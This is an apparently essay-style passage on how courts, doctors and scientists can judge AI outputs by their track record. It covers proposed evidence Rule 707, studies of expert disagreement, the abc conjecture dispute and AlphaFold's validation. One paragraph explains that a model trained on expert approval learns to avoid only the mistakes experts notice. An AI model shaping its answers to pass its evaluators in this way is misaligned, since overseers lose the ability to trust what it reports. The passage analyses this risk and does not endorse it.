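The expert won't always need all four. An engineer who has followed the whole argument about the kitchen wall can say so and leave out the chatbot's record. A specialist who can offer none of the four would help a patient more by saying that the system is right about 95% of the time on such cases, and that she has nothing to add, than by giving her signature.

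How often an expert refuses to endorse the system's answers is also informative. If an AI system is wrong 50 times in 1,000, a specialist who never errs should object at least 50 times, and the independent specialist in the example should object about 230 times. If a hospital's doctors object only five times in 1,000, the hospital knows that they are letting most of the system's mistakes through, even if it can't tell which ones.

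### Proposed Rule 707

American judges have been trying to write requirements of this kind into law. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 allows an expert to testify only if the judge finds it more likely than not that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule also covers experts who use AI to reach their conclusions, but it does not clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert, for example through a technician who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the example of a malpractice case with an AI report that concludes a doctor missed a diagnosis.

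The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap and published it for comment in August 2025. Under the proposal, a court could admit machine-generated evidence offered without an expert only if it met the standards of Rule 702 (*Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, 2026). Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

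Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee redrafted it in May 2026 but did not send the new version out for comment, its chair reports in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* reports that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed.

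The redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would let judges accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Furman reports that this was a compromise between commenters who wanted an expert in every case and others who thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. Under the committee's explanatory note, when nobody can explain a system's results, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert show how the system was trained and prove, for example with validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

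An expert who testified in that way would be vouching for the AI's track record, without claiming to follow its reasoning. The note lists questions for judges to ask about that record, including whether the tests resembled the present case and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system. These questions cover the track record well. Because the testimony would be about the track record, the best witness in the malpractice case might be a statistician who has never treated a patient.

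A cardiologist could contribute something different by reading the patient's file and reaching her own diagnosis before she opened the AI report. Neither the redraft nor its note requires this. If she testified that she agreed with the report, Rule 702 would apply instead of Rule 707, and she would have to explain how her experience led to her conclusion. That should rule out a bare "I agree", but if she had read the report first, she could easily find reasons for its diagnosis afterwards and believe them.

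A lawyer can bring this out in cross-examination only if he knows that the witness used AI. In November 2026, So's *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* reported an instruction that would at least give him that information, in line with a recommendation from the UK's Civil Justice Council. He could then ask what the witness had concluded before she saw the AI's answer, and a dated note in her file would settle the question.

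## What disagreement among experts shows

If the patient in that malpractice case hires a cardiologist, the hospital will probably hire another, and the two may disagree about whether the AI report is right. There are four likely reasons. One cardiologist may have misread the ECG, the trace of the heart's electrical activity, or given a verdict she would not repeat next month. They may come from rival schools that read the same trace differently. They may agree that the patient had a 2% chance of a heart attack but disagree about whether a good doctor orders a scan at that risk, which is a difference in values. Or the report may rely on a pattern in the trace that neither knows how to interpret, in which case neither verdict is worth much.

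### Telling the causes apart

To test whether experts disagree at random or because they belong to rival schools of thought, researchers can show an expert the same case again after she has forgotten it. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), Sara Jackson and colleagues had pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. A pathologist's second reading matched her first 92% of the time for invasive cancer, but only 53% of the time for atypia, which means abnormal cells that are not cancer. Different pathologists agreed with each other 89% and 43% of the time, respectively. They disagreed with one another about atypia only a little more often than they disagreed with themselves, so much of the disagreement was probably random. If rival schools had caused it, each pathologist would have repeated her own diagnosis.

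Another test is to let the experts talk. Discussion usually clears up a misreading, but it rarely converts anyone from one school to another.

| Cause | The same expert, months later | After discussion | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Often changes her verdict | The split narrows as people notice slips | More readings of the same case |
| Rival schools | Repeats her verdict | The split stays and follows people's training | A test that both schools accept in advance |
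| Different values | Repeats her verdict | They agree on the facts but not on the choice | A decision about whose values count |
| A claim beyond all of them | Guesses again, or repeats a shared mistake | The split may narrow towards the most confident speaker | An independent check |

A claim beyond all the experts' understanding is the hardest cause of disagreement to recognise, because it can look like any of the other causes. If the experts guess, their answers vary randomly. If they rely on what their teachers told them, they divide into schools, or may not disagree at all if they all had the same teachers.

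### Two committees, one pile of papers

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent 166 submitted papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, so if both had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on about 37.5%. Each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%.

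In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, report that rejected papers with higher scores later collected more citations, but accepted papers' scores did not correlate with citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but the finding fits the earlier point that rejecting is easier than accepting.

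Even a very high rate of agreement can mean little. In *DelegationBench* (2026), two reviewers judged whether 200 actions by AI agents were correct, and they agreed on 95.5% of them. But one marked 197 actions correct and the other 192, so they would have agreed on about 94.6% even if each had picked those actions at random. *Kappa*, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Here it was only 0.17. Of the eight actions that one reviewer called incorrect, the other called six correct. The reviewers were partly answering different questions, because they differed over how to mark an action that was safer than the expected one but not equivalent to it.

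### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Specialists agree much less when they judge which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to judge 135 research proposals written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

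Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. They matched 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards, both close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was clearly above chance only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, which matched 68% of the time. About half of those comparisons came from a single researcher.

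The finished benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. A stricter method gives 83%, but it covers only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Both figures are for pairs chosen because one researcher saw a clear difference, so researchers would probably agree less often about an ordinary pair.

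Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 28% of them, someone had misread a proposal, the text was confusing, or it was unclear how well the proposal answered the question. In 9%, one researcher did not know about relevant earlier work. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work. Disagreements between rival schools of thought might fall into this category. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which is closer to a difference in values. For example, one researcher preferred a simple first experiment that her partner found unoriginal. They hardly changed their rankings after hearing each other's reasons.

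The list has no category for proposals that neither researcher could judge. People rarely give inability to judge as the reason for their opinion, so a count of stated reasons would miss these cases. In a separate round, researchers compared the AI's proposals with reworded human ones and preferred the AI's about half the time. They also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the even split may not mean that the AI's proposals were as good as the human ones. Baig and colleagues attribute it mostly to noise and think the reviewers needed more time and a discussion. A commenter on *TASTE* at the forum LessWrong estimates that even in the main study, reading and discussion took only about ten minutes per proposal.

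The benchmark is meant to test AI models. The best model in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. No other model scored clearly above chance. Such scores probably reflect poor judgment, since some models changed their estimates considerably when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. But a model with better judgment than the researchers would also lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

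### What a majority is worth

When experts disagree, one option is to ask more of them and take a vote. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this helps. Suppose eleven experts answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 70% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least six of them are. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is C(11, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(11−*k*), where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from eleven. Adding these chances for *k* from 6 to 11 gives the majority a 92% chance of being right, compared with 70% for a single expert.

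If each expert is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 25%, so the panel is less reliable than its members. Adding experts makes this worse, and with 101 the majority would be right only about 2% of the time.

| Each expert is right | Two experts agree | Majority of eleven is right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 58% | 92% |
| 60% | 52% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
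| 40% | 52% | 25% |
| 30% | 58% | 8% |
| 5% | 90.5% | under 0.1% |

On yes-or-no questions, two experts who are each right 70% of the time and whose errors are unrelated agree on 58% of answers. Two who are each right 30% of the time agree equally often. The rate of agreement therefore cannot show whether a panel is reliable. To find that out, someone has to check some of the answers independently.

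If experts judge true-or-false claims less accurately than a coin toss would, something must be misleading them. Unfamiliar reasoning can do this in two ways. A true claim may look wrong because it conflicts with what the experts all learned, as the advice to boil instruments would have looked to eleven surgeons in 1800, or as AlphaGo's move 37 looked to a professional commentator. A false claim may look right if developers trained the model by rewarding answers that experts approve of, because the model learns to avoid the mistakes experts notice and the remaining mistakes are ones most experts accept. In both cases the experts make the same mistakes, so their errors are not independent across all questions.

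For this reason, unanimity can be misleading. Suppose the eleven experts judge 1,000 claims. On 900 ordinary claims, each expert is right 70% of the time. The other 100 depend on a concept that contradicts the experts' training, and on these each expert is right only 5% of the time. The panel will be unanimous and right on about 18 of the ordinary claims, and unanimous and wrong on about 57 of the others, so about three quarters of its unanimous verdicts will be wrong. With better experts, who are right about 95% of ordinary claims, only one unanimous verdict in ten would be wrong, but the wrong verdicts would look just as certain as the correct ones.

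### The abc dispute

Mathematicians normally settle whether a proof is right, but in one case they have failed to for more than a decade. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four long papers that he said proved the abc conjecture, which is about whole numbers *a* and *b* that have no common factor, and their sum *c*. The product of all the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c* is usually larger than *c*. An exception is 5 + 27 = 32, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5 and their product is only 30. According to the conjecture, if you raise the product to any fixed power above 1, such as 1.01, *c* is larger than the result in only finitely many cases.

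Mochizuki's proof uses his own theory, inter-universal Teichmüller theory, whose concepts were unfamiliar to almost all other number theorists. In 2018 two German number theorists, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with him. They left convinced that a crucial step, Corollary 3.12, does not follow. The theory uses labels to distinguish several copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix argued that the labels serve no real mathematical purpose and that the argument fails without them.

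In the comments on Peter Woit's blog post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, says that the theory treats a limited set of primes as if it were all the primes, and that separate "universes" hide the contradiction. He compares this to running the two halves of a faulty line of code on different computers so that no error message appears. Boyd reports Mochizuki's reply that Scholze and Stix simplified the theory so much that they left out the procedures it depends on. In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, Mochizuki (2025) treats the objections as mathematical misunderstandings.

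Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona rejects both positions. In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), he argues that Mochizuki's proof has a gap, that Scholze and Stix were wrong to think nobody could fill it, and that his own theory fills it. Following his argument takes a lot of preparation, and his *FAQ about the proof of the abc-conjecture* (2025) begins with a course of reading. Woit notes that Mochizuki and Scholze both disagree with Joshi, and that every expert he has asked is pessimistic about Joshi's proof.

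Random variation can't explain this dispute, because the two sides have held to their verdicts since 2018. Values can't explain it either, because the papers either prove the conjecture or they don't. Discussion usually settles such disputes in mathematics. One commenter on Woit's post says he has pointed out perhaps eight to ten serious errors in other people's papers over ten years. He says the authors typically thought for a couple of days that he had misunderstood, then agreed that there was a gap.

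The split over Mochizuki's proof fits both remaining explanations, that the experts belong to rival schools or that most of them lack the concepts needed to judge it. According to a press account quoted by the fact-checking site Lenz, most of the mathematical community is on one side and a small group loosely affiliated with Mochizuki is on the other. His supporters may accept the proof because they spent years learning concepts that the critics never acquired, or because they belong to his circle. An outsider can't tell which from knowing who is on each side.

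The critics still have the stronger case. Their objection is specific, and Boyd came to share it after long conversations with Mochizuki, so a lack of engagement doesn't explain his view. Woit sensibly says that before Joshi's proof is taken further, another expert must go through it, be convinced and be able to explain it to others. Mochizuki's supporters are convinced, but they haven't managed to explain the disputed step in a way that satisfies specialists outside their group.

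In 2026 the claimed proof still divided specialists, as Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* describes, though some mathematicians were trying to rescue the surrounding field, anabelian geometry, from the quarrel. In the discussion on Woit's post, Timothy Chow points out that a proof of the conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, would settle the main question at once. Failing to produce one would not settle it, because Mochizuki could blame the people writing the proof or Lean itself. At the time, Chow saw no sign that anyone on Mochizuki's side thought the project worthwhile. Mochizuki's *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) has since reported first steps with three colleagues, including "skeletal" Lean code for the step that leads to Corollary 3.12, but this outline does not yet answer Scholze and Stix.

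### Whether a split is a reason to stop listening

Experts can disagree often and still be useful, so deferring to them isn't pointless just because the abc dispute has experts on both sides. If experts are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make their errors independently, two of them will disagree on 42% of questions, but the majority of a group of eleven will be right 92% of the time.

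The argument is stronger when the experts belong to rival schools of thought, because a vote then mostly measures how many students each school has trained. Goldman's novice would do better to look at which school's past predictions came true. Mathematics also has a safe default that medicine lacks. While specialists disagree about a proof, everyone else can treat the conjecture as unproved, but a patient whose doctors disagree about an operation still has to decide whether to have it.

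Defenders of deference can reply that a split among experts is useful because it marks the claims that need checking. This is true when unfamiliar reasoning leaves experts guessing. Eleven experts who are each right 95% of the time will be unanimous on 57% of questions, but eleven who are guessing will almost never be unanimous, so a split is good evidence that the experts are guessing.

Disagreement does not reliably reveal errors when unfamiliar reasoning misleads all the experts in the same way. In the example of 1,000 claims, each expert judges 70% of ordinary claims correctly. The experts disagree on 98% of ordinary claims, but on only 43% of the claims that their training leads them to misjudge. A hospital that checked only the claims on which experts disagreed would spend nearly all its effort on ordinary claims and miss most of the shared mistakes. It would do better to also check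 a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

Before running a test, experts who disagree can each write down what result would change their minds. If they name the same test, they have a way to settle the dispute, and people often do agree once they know the outcome. When reviewers in *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) chose between two options after learning the outcome, 170 of their 172 clear preferences matched the benchmark's answer. But no outcome would settle whether a 2% risk of a heart attack justifies a scan, and the patient has a better claim to decide that than two cardiologists who disagree about it.

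## AlphaFold: accepting predictions because experiments agree

Structural biologists, who study the shapes of proteins, can usually name a laboratory measurement that would settle a disagreement about a shape. This has allowed them to rely on AlphaFold even though it is opaque.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred of them, that folds into a compact shape. This shape largely determines what the protein can do, including which drugs will bind to it. The order of the amino acids is called the *sequence*, and AlphaFold uses it to predict where the protein's atoms will be. *AlphaFold two years on*, a review from DeepMind (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), points out that laboratories can read sequences quickly but may take months to measure one structure. By 2022 the public database of AlphaFold's predictions held 214 million structures.

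### From sequence to structure

Biologists understand the main clue that AlphaFold uses. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one bulkier may do harm unless another mutation makes its neighbour smaller. As related proteins evolve in different species, the two positions therefore tend to change together. AlphaFold's input includes a table of related sequences, which contains many such pairs, and AlphaFold can also use the known structures of similar proteins.

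A neural network with millions of numerical weights converts this input into predicted atom positions. DeepMind set the weights by training the network on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures that laboratories have measured. A biologist who wanted to know why AlphaFold put an atom in one position rather than another would find only a very long series of multiplications.

Specialists disagree about what AlphaFold has learned. In a 2023 editorial, *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology*, Read, Baker and colleagues hold that programs of this kind learn patterns and contain almost no knowledge of physics and chemistry. Roney and Ovchinnikov tested AlphaFold by withholding the related sequences and giving it a range of right and wrong structures for each protein. Kovalevskiy and colleagues report that a score built from AlphaFold's outputs ranked these structures by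 accuracy almost perfectly, and better than a standard formula for a protein's energy. Roney and Ovchinnikov proposed that AlphaFold has learned something like the energy of a fold, and needs the related sequences mainly to find where to search. Biologists did not have to settle this before using the predictions, because a process can be reliable even when people don't understand how it works.

### Blind tests

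Most of the early evidence of AlphaFold's reliability came from CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a competition held every two years since 1994. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes the procedure. Laboratories that have measured a new structure tell the organisers before they publish it. The organisers release only the sequence, and the competing teams send in their predictions. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured structure, without knowing which team made each prediction.

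Before CASP, researchers usually tested their programs on structures that were already public. According to *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, even careful researchers risked tilting their predictions towards the known answer. Teams at CASP can't do this because they don't have the answer.

The usual score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the prediction over the measured structure and look at one carbon atom in each amino acid. They average the percentages of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and bonded carbon atoms in the chain are about 1.5 Å apart. A prediction with 70% of its atoms within 1 Å, 90% within 2 Å, 98% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å would score 89.5.

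Researchers treat a score above 90 as close to experimental quality. Predictions rarely scored that high before 2020, when AlphaFold 2 did so for most of the proteins in the CASP competition. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2024 round, in which 110 research groups made predictions for 101 measured targets. Scores for single proteins had barely risen since 2022. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who include CASP's organisers, think that predictions for most proteins already agree with experiment as closely as experimental error allows.

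For much of CASP's history, teams whose specialists helped with the predictions did better than fully automatic servers. In 2024 an automatic server had the best results for single proteins. Structural biologists' judgment about individual predictions, at least as those teams applied it, no longer gave the teams an advantage.

### AlphaFold's own confidence

AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called *pLDDT*. The score estimates how well the distances between nearby atoms would match those in a measured structure. Users treat scores above 90 as very high confidence and scores below 70 as low. A score of 90 does not mean a 90% chance of being right.

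A second measure, the *predicted aligned error*, gives the expected error in the position of one amino acid relative to another. Users need it because AlphaFold may predict two compact parts of a protein correctly but get the angle between them wrong. Read and colleagues point out that CASP scores can hide this mistake, because the assessors score the parts separately when the teams fail to predict how they fit together.

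A program's confidence scores are useful only if someone has checked them against results. DeepMind checked AlphaFold's score, pLDDT, during development and found that it was as likely to be too low as too high, with a correlation of 0.76 between predicted and actual accuracy. At CASP in 2024, one group supplied about 8,040 predictions for each of many proteins, and other groups tried to pick the best. Choosing by AlphaFold's own scores worked better than any of the independent methods.

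Other systems may not come with such a useful score. In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (December 2026), Zheng and colleagues asked general-purpose coding agents to predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but they were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts. A biologist who received five structures from such an agent would have little idea which to use.

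### 102 crystals

CASP measures how well predictions agree with finished experimental structures. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) used data closer to the raw measurements in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, pass X-rays through it and record how the rays scatter. From this they compute an *electron density map*, which shows where the electrons are, and then fit a model of the protein's atoms into the map. Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with 102 such maps, which they had computed themselves without using the original researchers' models from the Protein Data Bank.

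The average correlation with the map was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the deposited models, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of the difference came from predictions that were right locally but slightly bent or stretched overall. When the researchers corrected these distortions by computer, the predictions' average rose to 0.67.

Proteins are flexible, so a mismatch might mean only that the protein had taken a different shape in the crystal. To see how much this matters, the researchers collected 926 pairs of structures in which the same protein had crystallised in two different ways. The table compares AlphaFold's errors at each confidence level with the differences between the structures in these pairs.

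| | Median difference | Share of amino acids more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, confidence above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| AlphaFold, 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| AlphaFold, 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| AlphaFold, below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two different crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The confidence score clearly works, since errors grow steadily as it falls. But even where confidence is very high, the typical error is twice the difference between two crystals of the same protein, and one amino acid in ten is more than 2 Å out of place. A protein of 300 amino acids with very high confidence throughout would have about 30 that far out of place on average.

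Some of the very confident predictions were wrong. In a protein from research on how corals make chemicals called terpenes, AlphaFold placed six consecutive amino acids where the map showed nothing to match, while the deposited model fitted the map closely. In a less clear case, the prediction didn't match the map at two amino acids, but the map was faint there, so the protein may take several shapes at that point and AlphaFold may have predicted one of the rarer ones.

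Side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the main chain and do much of the binding, were also less accurate than a good CASP score might suggest. Among those predicted with at least moderate confidence, 20% differed substantially from the deposited model and 7% clearly contradicted the map, compared with 6% and 2% for the pairs of crystals. Terwilliger and colleagues also checked 733 amino acids that the original publications had singled out by name, and again 7% contradicted the map. AlphaFold did no better on these even though evolution constrains the amino acids that matter most to a protein's function more tightly, which might make them easier to predict.

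The sample was also favourable to AlphaFold, which gave very high confidence scores to 86% of the amino acids in these crystals but only 36% of those in human proteins as a whole. Many of the low scores in human proteins are for stretches that have no fixed shape, so they aren't all failures.

Terwilliger and colleagues conclude that biologists should treat the predictions as "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and confirm the details by experiment. How much confirmation a prediction needs depends on the question. Paul Adams, one of the researchers, told Berkeley Lab that AlphaFold's models are very useful for comparing the overall shapes of proteins to study evolution, but that they can't substitute for experimental data when a chemist wants to fit a drug into a protein.

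Adams may have been too strict about drug discovery. Researchers have since used both AlphaFold structures and measured ones to search for new molecules that bind to a protein, and *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes and three virtual screens* reports that the two yielded similar numbers of molecules, of similar quality. This may be because AlphaFold's structure, though different from the crystal structure, is sometimes another shape that the protein really takes. The researchers judged the searches by whether the molecules bound in the laboratory, which tested the predictions for the purpose chemists care about.

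Researchers studying midnolin, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, used an AlphaFold prediction as a hypothesis. AlphaFold predicted that two parts of midnolin close around a particular strand of its target. According to Kovalevskiy and colleagues, the researchers then altered or deleted that strand in several targets, and midnolin no longer bound to them. They could run this test without knowing why AlphaFold made the prediction, because they knew what should happen if it was right.

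### Experimental structures are models too

These comparisons depend on the experimental structures being right, but a crystallographer never sees atoms directly. The structure in the archive is her interpretation of a map, which may be unclear in places. After AlphaFold's success in 2020, some researchers argued that it might be more accurate than the comparisons suggested, or even more accurate than the deposited structures, because some of its apparent errors could be crystallographers' mistakes.

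AlphaFold's predictions can help researchers find possible errors in experimental structures. At CASP in 2024, predictions helped an assessor suggest improvements to three of the measured structures. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe another structure in which the original researchers had apparently shifted a stretch of amino acids by one or more positions along the chain. A model rebuilt with AlphaFold's help agreed well with the experimental map.

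But that isn't what usually happens. Terwilliger and colleagues went back to the maps and found that where the prediction and the deposited model differed, the map agreed much more closely with the deposited model. The maps themselves involve some interpretation. An X-ray detector records how strong the scattered waves are but not how their peaks line up, so researchers need a rough model of the protein to fill in the missing information. Terwilliger and colleagues used AlphaFold's predictions for this. Any resulting bias should have favoured AlphaFold, but the deposited models still fitted better.

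The objection is stronger as a warning about the future. AlphaFold learned from deposited structures, so it may have learned crystallographers' habitual mistakes. Crystallographers now often start from an AlphaFold prediction, and by January 2023 the archive already held about 850 structures whose publications had used the program. Predictions and experimental structures could come to share errors, like the specialist who makes most of the AI's mistakes, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence. The *free R value* is a partial safeguard. To calculate it, crystallographers set aside a small share of the X-ray measurements, fit the structural model to the rest, and check how well it accounts for the measurements set aside. An error copied from AlphaFold should make that fit worse, though the effect of a small error might be too slight to notice.

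Checks of this kind don't show that the protein has the same shape in a living cell as in a crystal. Read and colleagues note that acidity, temperature and the binding of other molecules can change which shape a protein is most likely to take, and that researchers will need experiments to measure these effects for the foreseeable future.

### Have the successors learned chemistry?

Newer programs such as AlphaFold 3 predict how a protein and another molecule fit together, which is called *co-folding*. They do very well on standard tests. In one, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of small molecules within 2 Å of the correct position, compared with 38% for the best earlier program. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) asked whether such programs have learned why molecules bind.

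Masters and colleagues first tested four programs on CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a strong negative charge, and positively charged amino acids help hold it in its pocket. All four programs placed it in the right pocket. The researchers then changed every amino acid lining the pocket to glycine, the smallest one, which removed nearly everything that had held the ATP in place, but all four programs still put it there. Next they filled the pocket with phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that should have pushed the ATP out. Some programs moved it slightly, but two left it entirely inside the pocket, and several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms.

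The structure of CDK2 with ATP was in the programs' training data, so they may have been reproducing a memorized answer. But three of the four did much the same with MEK1 bound to an inhibitor, a structure that was not in the training data. Masters and colleagues also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Among those where it was very confident, it placed the molecule correctly in 78% before any changes. After the researchers destroyed the binding site, it still put the molecule in the old position in 42% to 52%, depending on how they did it. Its confidence scores therefore gave little warning of these errors.

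Masters and colleagues inferred from chemistry, not from laboratory measurements of the altered proteins, that the molecules should no longer bind. Some of those proteins might not fold at all. Still, two atoms can't occupy the same space, and a chemist doesn't need an experiment to reject a structure in which they do. Domain experts found a fault in a system whose calculations they could not follow because its output was in terms they understood and broke rules they knew.

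The programs passed at least one test. When the researchers gradually blocked the parts of a sugar molecule that help it bind, Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the binding pocket at the first change, and AlphaFold 3 moved it out step by step. The results also don't refute Roney and Ovchinnikov, who were ranking the folds of proteins with no other molecules attached. A network might learn a good deal about which folds are stable and much less about which drugs bind to them.

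The 2024 CASP round found other weak areas. Predictions for RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds, were almost all poor unless someone had already measured a similar structure. Of ten targets that can take several distinct shapes, the assessors counted five as partial successes, and anyone accurately predicted a previously unknown shape for only one. Programs often placed drug molecules well but were bad at predicting how strongly they bind. The ranking of molecules by binding strength had a Kendall's tau of only 0.42, so, ties aside, about 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the teams the measured structures did not help.

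In the latest round, which ended in Rome in November 2026, a team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and complexes of several molecules, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Its system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects from the structures they produce. A method can come first without its predictions being close enough to experimental results for a biologist to rely on them.

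### Where the precedent stops

A biologist has good grounds to accept a very confident prediction for an ordinary protein, even though she can't follow how the network produced it. She understands what the prediction means, because it consists of atom positions. Independent assessors have compared such predictions for many similar proteins with measurements that weren't available to the program. The confidence score was a fair guide to which parts to doubt.

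Suppose instead that she finds a protein with no known relatives, in a deep-sea microbe. She still understands the prediction, and a laboratory could still test it. But AlphaFold's record comes mostly from proteins with many relatives, whose sequences supply the paired mutations. In the 2024 CASP round, accuracy depended little on how many related sequences the teams could find, but few targets had only a handful, so a weakness on such proteins could have gone unnoticed. AlphaFold would probably give its prediction for the microbe's protein a low confidence score if the prediction were wrong, but she would have less reason than usual to trust a high score.

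She may not be able to test many such proteins either. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports that in May 2026 an atlas of predictions from another program, ESMFold2, vastly enlarged the set of proteins with a predicted structure. Laboratories will never measure the structures of more than a small fraction of these proteins.

AlphaFold has a track record of predicting the shapes of natural proteins, but its familiar-looking output can also lead people to rely on it where it has no track record, such as in predicting the effects of mutations. Imagine a doctor who finds a mutation in a patient's gene and runs the altered sequence through AlphaFold. The program predicts the same shape as for the normal protein, with high confidence, so he concludes that the mutation is harmless. Read and colleagues warn against this inference, because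 a sequence with one changed amino acid can fit the same patterns even if the change makes the real protein fall apart.

Researchers can sometimes measure how often predictions with a given score are right. AlphaFold also scores its predictions of how two proteins meet, and users would like to read these scores as the chance that the predicted interface is good. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) converts them into well-calibrated probabilities with a standard statistical correction, so that about 80% of the interfaces given a probability of 80% turn out to be good. The correction needs cases where the true structure is known, so the experiments have to come first.

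### 322 designed proteins

Scientists also use AI systems to design proteins that do not exist in nature and so have no measured structure to predict. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose models can design such proteins using reasoning and code. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to bind to them. Specialised programs then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test.

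Unlike AlphaFold, these models write out their reasoning. OpenAI says this reasoning suggests that the models draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology (quoted in らぼまる, *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表*, 2026). A protein engineer could read a model's reasons for proposing a shape and might well find them convincing. But when Onava, a protein company, made and tested 322 of the designs, only 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. Successes per target ranged from 18 for the immune protein IL-17A to one for TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells (oaoage, *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合*, 2026).

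Suppose a specialist had reviewed all 322 designs before the test, approving 80% of those that bind and rejecting 80% of those that don't. She would have approved 28 of the 35 good designs and about 57 of the 287 bad ones. Of the designs she approved, 33% would have succeeded, compared with 11% of all the designs. Her advice would be valuable if each test were expensive, but it could not replace the tests, because two in three of the designs she approved would still have failed.

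Programs already do some of this sorting. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers raised their success rate 8- to 30-fold by keeping only designs for which AlphaFold predicted with high confidence how the two proteins would fit together. OpenAI's designs had also passed through specialised programs before Onava tested them, and almost nine in ten still failed.

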